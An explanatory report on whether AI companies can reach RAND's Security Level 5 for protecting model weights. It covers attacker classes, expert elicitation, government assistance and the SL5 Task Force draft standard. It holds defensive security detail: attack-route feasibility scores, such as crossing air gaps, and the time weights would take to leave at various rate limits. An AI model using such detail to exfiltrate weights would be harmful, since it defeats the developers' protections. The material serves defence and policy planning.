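# Whether frontier AI companies can reach Security Level 5, with or without government help, and how long it would take

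## What Security Level 5 is and what counts as government assistance

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five security levels that the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) defined for protecting the weights of the most capable AI models. A system at this level could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the world's strongest states. Current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project in which company security staff, data-centre operators and people from government are working out how to reach that level. It is still unclear how far companies can get by themselves, what a state would need to supply, and how many years the work would take.

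A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they hold its abilities. A frontier model's weights take up several terabytes. Producing them requires data, research and a great deal of computing. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who copies the weights avoids all of that work and expense. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure engineers fix before training. RAND priced the computing power in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to infer it from them. The thief can then use the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

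RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to protect than other AI assets. The file is large, so moving it takes time and leaves traces, and most people who use a model don't need to read all of it. RAND left out the theft of training data, source code and architecture, as well as attacks that tamper with a model or take it offline.

### The attackers and the levels

RAND built its levels from the attacker's side. It first sorted hacking and spying operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and then defined each security level by the class that a system should stop. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, reprint the definitions, which come down to this:

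| Level | Operations it should stop | People | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access to the company |
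| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, in varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

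An OC5 operation has ten times the staff of an OC4 operation and a hundred times the budget. A leading state can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers the handful it cares about most. The budgets understate the resources a defender faces because they cover only the specific operation. RAND points out that a state that already has a stock of zero-days (software flaws the vendor does not know about) pays little extra to use one more.

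RAND defines SL5 in weaker terms than the lower levels. It wrote that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacks in question, but that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most". A company could meet that definition and still lose its weights to a single successful operation, and it could not undo the theft. Later authors have changed the definition, sometimes without saying so. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the Task Force's first draft of a technical standard, drop the word "most". Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, asks for a 95 per cent chance of defeating an OC5 attempt to steal the weights in under two months. That is stricter than RAND's definition on probability but covers a shorter period, since RAND's attacker may spend years.

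Each level also has a benchmark, RAND's list of the minimum measures it thought the level would take. The SL5 benchmark includes a completely isolated network for storing weights, supervised access for everyone, mathematical verification of key hardware, and suppliers who are either in-house or extremely reliable. It also includes protection equivalent to what the United States requires for its most closely held secrets, and eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. RAND said the benchmarks were guidance, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A company could therefore implement every measure and still be vulnerable to an OC5 operation, or could in principle reach SL5 by other means.

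### What RAND found, and three questions

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible." The main obstacle was that some of the necessary products did not exist. RAND believed that off-the-shelf tools and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, so engineers would have to develop several of the SL5 measures. But RAND had left out any measure that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown.

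RAND also said that realising all the SL5 measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community". This judgement is hedged and applies to the full list of measures, so a company might still find a different route. RAND did not specify how much help would be needed.

RAND has since revised the first statement for one use of AI. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running models that have already finished training. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, joins them with data diodes (devices that let information pass in one direction only) and relies on mathematical proof for the critical components. According to the report, builders could start on such a facility today using proven technologies. Because the facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical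 access, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. The next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the claim rests on engineering argument and has not been tested in a working facility. It also doesn't cover most of an AI company's work. The 2024 report listed five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at a customer's site. Researchers, for example, change their software constantly, so a fixed-software facility would do little for them.

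Asking whether companies can reach SL5 often combines three questions: whether anyone can reach it, whether a company can do so without a state, and how long it would take. These questions can have different answers. A facility may be buildable with existing technology but still need staff whom no private employer has the legal power to vet properly. A company may be able to do everything itself, but too slowly to matter. A time estimate is also of little use unless we know how much help it is based on. Dean reports a poll of security professionals in which there was some consensus that SL5 would take more than six months and top-priority government assistance, but those who gave that answer did not say how long a company would need by itself.

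Experts disagree about whether SL5 is possible. Some of those RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, no amount of money or government help would get a company to SL5, and there would be no need to ask whether it requires that help or how long it would take.

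### Having the option and using it

Much of the current work aims to prepare companies for SL5 rather than have them operate at it. The SL5 Task Force's goal is "optionality", which means having the slow parts ready so that a company can switch SL5 on within three to six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues want that option in place by 2028 or 2029, with activation taking no more than six months.

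The split exists because some requirements cannot be hurried. Buildings, chip features and a trained security organisation take years, and Thiergart and colleagues devote their first draft to these long-lead items. Operating at SL5 imposes a daily burden. RAND's benchmark ranks security so far above availability that it forbids staff to plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, argues that creating the option to operate at SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, because the tools can sit unused until they are needed. That seems right for research, though somebody still has to pay for the tools. A company could therefore fully meet the Task Force's date without ever operating at SL5, so "SL5 by 2028/2029" is not a forecast of secure operation.

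### Weights, research ideas and sabotage

A date for reaching SL5 also means little unless it specifies what is being protected. Besides weights, an AI company holds algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Stealing weights gives a thief one working model at once, while stealing a training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the computers and engineers to use it. Insights are also far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some are short enough to be overheard in conversation. By Dean's figures, a thief must take about 2 terabytes a month to steal weights but only about 1 kilobyte to steal the month's important ideas, a ratio of two billion (Dean writes "around a million"). Limiting how much data can leave a building therefore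 helps greatly to protect weights but does almost nothing to protect insights. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give insights a separate set of five security levels, and note that a company might reasonably aim for the fourth level on weights and only the second on insights. At their fifth level for insights, staff working on the top compartments may belong to only one of them, nobody works on the insights from home, and the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. In Dean's scenario, weights reach SL5 around the end of 2027, and the leading American company's secrets reach it only in 2028.

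Unlike theft, sabotage involves inserting something harmful, such as poisoned training data or a hidden backdoor, or stopping the machines. RAND left sabotage out of scope in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues include it, along with the protection of research ideas, and define the aim of SL5 as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all a laboratory's critical assets. They add that the building rules a facility must follow depend on whether the owner fears only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys or also sabotage, theft of ideas and AI systems that act against their operators, so two companies could both announce SL5 for the same year and mean facilities built to quite different rules.

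### The kinds of government assistance

RAND excluded government action from the scope of its 2024 report, so details of what "assistance" might include have to come from later work. Nevo's list, the fullest, ranges from advice to a state-owned data centre.

Guidance on matters such as controlling access to weights is a light form of government help. Guidance that anyone can download hardly counts as assistance, because every company already has it. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, base their draft on the American government's published security controls and its rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and a company can follow both without asking permission. A more useful definition of assistance is help that a state gives to particular companies.

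Sharing intelligence counts as government assistance. Nevo wants American agencies to report regularly on plots to steal, modify or sabotage AI systems, and to speed up security clearances for key company staff so they can read the reports. Nevo also proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems with zero-days, physical break-ins and deception, because commercial testers cannot replicate the most advanced state techniques. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, proposes opening government penetration testing and personnel vetting to AI developers on a voluntary basis. It rates the security gained from voluntary collaboration alone as low, since such collaboration would reach only selected areas and willing firms.

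A private employer can check references, but deeper vetting may need exceptions to employment law, for which Nevo cites the rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. A government can also share technology. Nevo mentions methods of making hardware resist tampering and of suppressing the stray signals it emits, some of which the US government has so far declined to share. Finally, a government can fund research into secure chips and verified software, and help secure supply chains by tracing components to their makers, listing trusted suppliers and perhaps keeping a strategic reserve of critical parts.

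The most extensive form of government assistance would be providing the data centre itself. Nevo thinks a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely to be built without government support, and proposes starting with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. Full-scale SL5 facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them through partnerships with industry, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

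Compulsion is hard to place on this scale. The strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch would be based on an act of Congress and let a regulator fine developers or suspend their work. A milder one would require companies to meet security standards before selling to federal agencies, including the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data. Neither rule by itself would give a company a new capability, though either could make it buy one. The strict regime would also provide real assistance, however, because government teams could do the penetration testing.

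Deeper government help carries a risk, because the agencies best able to imitate an OC5 attacker are those that can mount such operations themselves, and a company that invites them in shows them where it is weak. RAND mostly assumed a foreign attacker, and warned that companies would find protection much harder if their home state's own services used their powers against them. With the most extensive help on Nevo's list, the company no longer owns the building where its weights are kept safe. This can fairly be called SL5 with government help, but it differs from reaching that level after a few classified briefings, and a forecast that combines the two is hard to use.

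## How expert elicitation has been used to estimate the requirements

No company operates at SL5, so nobody can measure what it takes to get there. The list of requirements comes instead from expert elicitation, a planned procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements. The largest such exercise on AI security was done for RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined the five levels. The report describes in detail what attackers can do and what might stop them, but contains almost nothing about how long the defences would take to build.

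### How RAND turned interviews into a benchmark

RAND interviewed 32 people, or 31 according to the report's conclusion. Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six held other senior posts there. Six were government national-security staff who specialised in information security, six were prominent industry security experts, four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. So 18 of the 32 worked or had worked at frontier AI organisations, which would have to carry out the measures. They know how such an organisation runs, but they also have a stake in how much security outsiders expect of it. The six government staff were the most likely to have first-hand knowledge of a top-priority state operation.

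RAND's researchers first defined five attacker classes, OC1 to OC5, with the experts' advice. They then listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct routes that bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories. They normally included a vector only if there was a documented case of its real use. They made exceptions for vectors that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and for vectors that several experts testified attackers had used, although no public evidence existed. The second exception covers a few advanced state techniques, so outsiders cannot check those against public evidence.

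Experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each attacker class, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. In later rounds RAND showed the experts its tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally it held in-person workshops where they could argue with one another.

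RAND asked the experts to score a single operation by the most capable attacker in the class against an average technology company with only the widely available protections of SL1. If a route consisted of defeating a particular defence, the experts were to assume that the company had that defence. An attack counted as a success if it moved the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief still needed other attacks to get them out. The estimate also had to cover three conditions together: the weakness exists at the target, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to bear the cost and risk.

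In the last stage, RAND took security measures from government guidance, security reports, academic papers and the interviews, and assigned each to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the route the measure defends against. RAND then adjusted these assignments in further rounds of consultation to allow for how measures interact and for the need for several layers in case one fails.

### From a score to a measure

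The scores below come from RAND's table. The last column applies the rule to them.

| Attack route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Level at which defences start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | SL3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
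| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Side-channel attacks read secrets from the physical traces of a computation, such as its timing or the stray signals that equipment gives off. For these attacks, RAND's experts gave amateurs, professional opportunists and crime syndicates a score of 1 and a standard state operation a 2, so the defences start at SL4. The SL4 benchmark therefore includes keeping the machines that hold weights out of rooms with untrusted devices, out of sight of windows and away from thin walls shared with strangers.

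An OC5 operation scores 3, and the SL5 benchmark goes much further. It adds noise and time delays to the connections that lead out of the protected environment, and it requires computations to take the same time whatever the values of the weights, so that timing reveals nothing about them. The rule cannot produce this second step, because it sets only where defences against a route begin, not how much stronger they must become at the next level. RAND and its experts decided that through discussion, and RAND acknowledges that this part was not a "strict formulaic process".

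This matters more for SL5 than for any other level. Of the 38 routes, military takeover is the only one that first scores above 1 at OC5, and the armed guards in the SL5 benchmark would be very unlikely to stop an army. Everything else that sets SL5 apart, including the fully isolated network and the eight independent layers, comes from judgements about how much better an OC5 attacker is at things an OC4 attacker can already try. The scores support a large gap between the two, since OC5 operations get the top score on 20 of the 38 routes and OC4 operations on nine. But the choice of eight layers, rather than six or twelve, can't be derived from the scores.

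RAND also reports that eight routes are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, though its published scores give nine and the summary figure at the front of the report gives "about a dozen". These routes explain why SL4 and SL5 differ so much from ordinary corporate security, since a company that worries only about criminals has no reason to prepare for most of them. Six of the nine involve physical access or people: evading a building's access controls, breaking into protected hardware, an armed break-in, a military takeover, planting an employee, and putting pressure on the organisation itself.

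The central measure in SL5 is an air gap, the absence of any connection to the outside world. The experts nonetheless gave an OC5 operation a 60 to 80 per cent chance of getting digital access across one. That estimate is for a typical isolated network, not one built to RAND's SL5 benchmark, and getting in is easier than getting terabytes out. Still, the estimate explains why the benchmark includes so many measures besides isolation.

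### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they disagreed over details, with some wanting the level slightly higher and others slightly lower. They split at SL4 and SL5, where some thought SL3 was sufficient and others thought OC5 could not be stopped. Neither group has reason to endorse a compromise benchmark set between their positions.

The scores follow the same pattern, with experts agreeing far more on what OC1 to OC3 can do than on what OC4 and OC5 can do. Their scores varied little for most ordinary digital attacks and a great deal for physical intrusion, supply chains, human spying and access to isolated networks. The two most disputed routes were side-channel attacks, the example worked through above, and having large numbers of zero-days.

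Secrecy is probably part of the explanation. Many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. An expert who has seen such cases will score the same route differently from one who has read only the published record, and a workshop can't resolve the disagreement if the first expert isn't allowed to explain the score. This is a reason to give the more worried experts extra weight on OC5, but a limited one, because secrecy also keeps others from checking mistaken claims. RAND leans towards the worried side and warns that its scores may understate the threat, since capable states are likely to have methods unknown to outsiders.

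Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, which directly affects what SL5 would require of a company. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others replied that such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or not worth the trade-off. RAND responded by restricting what people can do with the weights as well as how many can do it. Its SL3 benchmark lets up to 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, up to 50 use them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. Most researchers would then never need read access to the weights. This only partly resolves the dispute, because many existing research tools, including popular ones for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings, require full access.

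Experts also disagreed about limits on how much data may leave a system that holds weights. Some considered them an extremely useful safeguard that legitimate users would barely notice, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal work. For SL4, RAND recommends that hardware limit total network output each year to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5 per cent. For SL5, it recommends that no more than 50 gigabytes a month leave the isolated network by any means, including discs. RAND also advises companies to assume that a thief could make do with a compressed or partial copy a tenth of the full size or smaller. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 200 gigabytes, which could leave within the SL5 limit in four months. The limit alone would therefore not protect a model of that size, though several people would also have to approve each transfer. RAND says that the right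 threshold needs more research.

Experts strongly agreed that insiders are a major source of risk and that well-run basic security infrastructure is essential. They also agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing is the strategic next step for protecting weights and is feasible in the near term, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted and isolated from the host machine during processing.

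The experts agreed more about which measures belong in each benchmark than about which ones provide the most protection, and this makes a schedule harder to estimate. If a company knew that three measures supplied nearly all the protection, it could build those first, and its schedule would depend on them. Without that knowledge, it has to wait for the slowest measure on the list or guess which ones it can leave out. The experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to do the most harm to productivity and culture.

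### How much weight the scores can bear

RAND's procedure suits its purpose of giving companies and governments a shared vocabulary, but it is less suited to answering precise questions about SL5. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. An expert who skipped a score may have agreed with it or known nothing about the subject. Seeing a tentative number first also tends to pull people's own answers towards it.

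Each final score is the researchers' estimate of the conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than an average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The researchers also set aside claims that documented attacks contradicted, such as the claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done. Both choices are sensible, but they put a good deal of the researchers' own judgement into the table. RAND did not publish the individual answers, so the 3 for OC5 side-channel attacks could mean that everyone said 3, or that half said 1 and half said 5. Those two cases would call for very different spending.

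The cut-off in the placing rule is lenient on defenders, because a score of 1 can mean an almost one-in-five chance of success. If each attempt by a crime syndicate had an independent 10 per cent chance of succeeding by some route, seven attempts would give better than even odds that at least one worked (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). The rule would still require no defence against that route at SL3. RAND acknowledges that many attempts raise the total risk, but the rule does not account for this.

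A larger gap is that the scores describe attacks on a company at SL1, so they indicate how badly a company needs better defences but not how well those defences would work. No expert estimated the chance that an OC5 operation would succeed against a system with every SL5 measure in place, so the claim that such a system "could plausibly" stop most of these operations is not backed by a numerical estimate. The scores also date from 2024, and RAND marked seven routes, including social engineering and all five AI-specific ones, as likely to change very rapidly.

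RAND's elicitation hardly dealt with time. The interview questions, printed in an appendix, cover attack routes, priority measures, costs, points of dispute and further reading. None concerns how long a measure or a level would take to put in place, or what a government would have to supply. The follow-up rounds dealt with definitions, scores and the contents of the benchmarks. The interviews were informal, so some experts may have raised these subjects on their own. On timing, the report says only that some of the efforts "may require years to implement", and advises a company that needs to climb several levels within a few years to start the slow items of the higher levels early. RAND also states that the full SL5 list will probably require help from the national-security community, but doesn't report how many experts agreed.

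### The second RAND exercise

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a sequel in July 2026, on protecting the research ideas behind AI models. Its design is better documented than the earlier study's. Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by correspondence. They rated attack routes and defences on worksheets before the workshop, and the researchers interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Three participants specialised in human-intelligence attacks and three in hardware security, more than on a typical software-security panel, but only one listed AI research as a specialty.

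The main advance was to rate defences as well as attacks. For each route, the researchers calculated a "gap score", the difference between the experts' ratings of the attacker's capability and the countermeasures' strength. In an invented example, if experts rated OC5 attackers 5 on a route and the top level's defences 3, the gap would suggest that the level was too weak on that route. The researchers used these gaps to tighten or loosen each level. The 2024 scores left open whether the defences at a level would hold, and the gap scores come closer to answering that.

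The ratings were cruder. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers pooled and converted to a five-point scale. A high score therefore mainly reflects how many experts said yes. Ten experts who are each 55 per cent confident that an attack is feasible would produce the same score as ten who are certain.

The sequel also helps explain the split over the top levels. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that acoustic damping, shielded rooms and similar physical measures were necessary or worth the money. Participants from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential for defending against states. Both camps generally accepted that strong measures would be very costly and that there was a security need for them, but they disagreed about whether the assets were worth the expense. Better forecasting would not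 settle that part of the dispute, because it is about values and priorities.

The sequel treats timing much as the first report did, in slightly more detail. It says that the isolated facilities of the highest level need specialised construction, strict accreditation and possibly coordination with government, which "can take years to complete". It also says that vetted staff and separate supply chains need sustained investment long beforehand. The researchers did not ask their experts to estimate how many years the work would take.

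### A survey with a budget and a deadline

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to addressing the question of time. It asked researchers to rate, on five-point scales, how much they agreed with two statements about each of 105 areas of AI reliability and security. The first, which measured importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, which measured tractability, was that an extra $10 million over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Of 515 people invited, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025, each rating only the fields they knew.

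Several of the areas that SL5 depends on came out as important but hard to advance on that budget:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |

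O'Brien and colleagues conclude that such areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years, and recommend coordinated spending above $10 million over two to five years. The general conclusion is plausible and fits RAND's view that some SL5 products still had to be developed, but the evidence is thin. Only four people rated weight security. A 3 on this scale means "neutral", so a 3.25 is mild agreement that $10 million would help and does not show that the problem is intractable. Only one respondent gave government as their main affiliation, and most were machine-learning or computer scientists. The survey also measured progress in research, not the completion of a working system, and did not cover companies that could spend a hundred times as much, which would be in a different position. Even so, fixing a sum and a deadline was useful because it made respondents answer the same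 question.

### A forecasting workshop on government control

A small workshop used a more formal procedure on a related question. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes how six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy spent three hours forecasting online. They estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that such a system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model.

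The workshop used the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is related to the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and revise their own. The original Delphi method aims at consensus, while IDEA lets participants keep disagreeing. Participants were first trained in expressing uncertainty, then independently wrote down their estimates and reasons. They next read each other's responses under pseudonyms, looked at data on 35 past American innovations, discussed their differences and gave final estimates, which the organisers averaged.

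The result was 34 per cent, with an average 90 per cent interval of 11 to 61 per cent. Forecasters averaged 28 per cent and policy experts 40 per cent. A government-led consortium of laboratories was the most likely form at 14 per cent, followed by a single private contractor at 9 per cent. Weighting the five categories of innovation in the historical data equally would have suggested 59 per cent, so the participants evidently thought AI differed from the precedents. Their estimates changed very little after discussion.

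The 34 per cent figure applies only to the extreme case in which the state takes charge of the project, and the participants were not forecasting how secure that project would be. It is not the chance that companies will get government help with SL5, because the definition excludes security assistance to a company that keeps control of its own model, which covers most of the forms such help might take.

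The method is more useful here than the result. The wide interval shows how little the group knew, whereas a RAND score of 3 looks the same whether the experts were confident or unsure. Participants also estimated each of the five forms of government project separately, so their answers could be checked for consistency. The five estimates added up exactly to the overall estimate for seven of the eleven participants, were one point out for three, and were eight points out for one. However, the exercise was small, with eleven people and three hours, and the report acknowledges that the IDEA protocol is too new for anyone to know how accurate it is over long periods.

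Language models could make such panels much cheaper. Several models could be assigned the roles of a chip designer, a clearance official and an intelligence officer, make separate estimates, and revise them after seeing the others' reasons. This could help to test the wording of questions or find missing steps in a schedule before busy experts see them. The estimates would be weak evidence about SL5, because the hardest disagreements in RAND's interviews concerned operations that never became public, and a model trained on public text has no more access to those than an outside expert. Ten instances of one model would also miss the same things, so close agreement among them would be little evidence that they were right.

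### What an elicitation of duration would ask

A good study of how long SL5 takes would first need to define what counts as reaching it. RAND's definition is unsuitable because no one can observe the date on which a system first "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 attacks. The question needs a stated scope, such as weights only, and a stated standard. For example, a team of government attackers with OC5 resources might have to judge that its chance of stealing the weights within two years was below 10 per cent. That threshold is arbitrary, but stating one would help experts estimate the same thing. Experts should also give separate dates for having SL5 ready to switch on and for running frontier work under it every day.

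An expert who thinks SL5 is impossible would answer "never", which cannot be averaged with "four years". The study should therefore first ask experts how likely it is that SL5 can be achieved, and then how long it would take if it can.

The next step is to ask each expert how long the work would take from a given starting date and budget under three levels of government help: none, intelligence and staff vetting, and a facility that the state builds and owns. The differences between those estimates would indicate how many years the help would save, which can't be determined from any of the exercises above. The experts would also need to know how much lost productivity the company would accept, since RAND's interviewees disagreed most about the measures that reduce productivity most.

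The total time is hard to estimate directly, so the study should break the work into parts: the building, the secure hardware, the verified software, the vetted staff, the trusted suppliers, and the final integration and testing. Experts would give an early, a middle and a late date for each part, and say which parts have to wait for others. Adding up the middle estimates would be wrong where the work runs in parallel, and taking the latest of them would be too optimistic. Suppose five parts each have an even chance of being finished within three years, and their delays are independent. The chance that all five are finished by then is one in 32, or about 3 per cent. For the whole to have an even chance, each part would need a chance of about 87 per cent. In practice, delays are linked because one shortage of money or staff can hold up everything, so the chance of finishing all five on time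 would be higher than 3 per cent. Even so, combining specialists' honest middle estimates for their own parts will usually produce a date for the whole that is too early.

The choice of people matters more than their number. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* cites research finding that groups of six to twelve capture most of the gain in accuracy from adding forecasters. Each part of the schedule therefore needs its own small group of specialists: people who have built accredited government facilities for one part, chip engineers for another, and officials who process clearances for staffing. Professional forecasters should also take part. The same report notes that the best of them have beaten subject experts over periods of about a year, though evidence for longer periods is limited. Everyone should write down a first estimate and then see how long comparable programmes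 took. A parallel session for people with clearances could show whether classified information changes the estimates, even if only the size of the change were made public.

Finally, the organisers should publish every individual estimate anonymously and include some questions that resolve soon, such as whether a company will have opened a purpose-built secure facility within 18 months. The group could then see whose forecasts had been accurate so far and revise its longer-range forecasts accordingly.

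## What the SL5 Task Force's draft standard would have companies build

RAND's experts listed security measures but left engineers to work out how to build them. The SL5 Task Force took up that work and published version 0.1 of its draft standard in March 2026. Thiergart and five colleagues wrote the draft after about nine months of workshops and research, and about 100 specialists worked on the technical side. Its named contributors include Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. Contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft, and it does not bind their employers.

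The draft covers only long-lead requirements, and most of it is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text, adds guidance and fills in values that the catalogue leaves blank. For example, one control in the catalogue requires two people to approve any command that an organisation considers sensitive. The draft applies this especially to operations on protected weights, and requires one of the two people to come from the most heavily vetted tier of staff. A company that already follows the catalogue can quickly see what would change. But a company that met every requirement in the draft would still lack most ordinary high-security controls. Thiergart and colleagues plan to take those from Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret data.

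Thiergart and colleagues wrote mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, and this assumption shapes the whole design. Each company decides which of its models are dangerous enough to count as "covered", so two companies could both meet the standard while one protected far fewer models.

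Four of the draft's five streams are mostly engineering. The fifth, staff vetting, depends largely on what the law lets a private employer do.

### An isolated network with a stricter core

The draft standard would have companies build an SL5 Network that has no connection to any outside network and holds everything they need to develop, train and use their covered models internally. The network contains weight enclaves, which hold the only machines that can read covered weights directly. Companies would train, fine-tune and run models in these enclaves, and do interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) there too.

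An enclave runs only programs that staff have tested, cryptographically signed and put on a list of permitted software. Interactive coding is forbidden, so a researcher cannot open a session and try things out on the weights. The rules are looser in the wider network, where Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run their own experiments. A model in the enclave might design an experiment that would then run on a confined machine outside it.

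Companies could buy most of the parts for such a network today, but nobody has shown that frontier research stays productive under these rules. Interpretability researchers would probably suffer most, because they need direct access to the weights and often work by trial and error. The Task Force plans to measure how an air gap affects researchers' output and is prototyping an SL5 data centre with frontier companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research-training programme MATS that recruits fellows for the project.

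This structure would be hard to impose on a laboratory that is already running. Each enclave must fit inside one physical facility, so a company's choice of site limits the size of its secure training runs for years. Engineers would also have to rewrite any tool that relies on live access to the weights.

The wider network may span several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even this would keep out a state, and they list it among their three main open questions. RAND's 2024 SL5 benchmark is stricter. It allows outside connections to the isolated network only for uses critical to production, and requires staff to do everything else on site.

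### How fast the weights could leave

Some data has to leave an enclave, or the model inside would be useless. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to cap the rate of outgoing data, so that the cap holds even if an attacker controls the software inside undetected. They don't give a figure, and each company would set its own based on the size of its models and the attackers it fears. The right threshold is another of the draft's open questions.

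A worked example shows what is at stake. A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits. Through a connection of 1 gigabit per second, the whole model could leave in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second it would take 16 million seconds, about 185 days. The reduced copy that RAND thinks might satisfy a thief, a tenth of the size, would leave ten times faster:

| Outgoing limit | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Reduced copy (200 gigabytes) |
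|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's SL5 cap), about 154 kilobits per second | 3.3 years | 4 months |
| 5 per cent of the weights a year (RAND's SL4 example), about 25 kilobits per second | 20 years | 2 years |

For a model of this size, RAND's fixed SL5 cap of 50 gigabytes is six times looser than its SL4 example. The SL5 benchmark includes all the SL4 measures, so the SL4 limit would still apply to network connections, while the SL5 cap would apply to everything that leaves. The two limits are equal for a model of 12 terabytes, and the SL5 cap is stricter for larger models.

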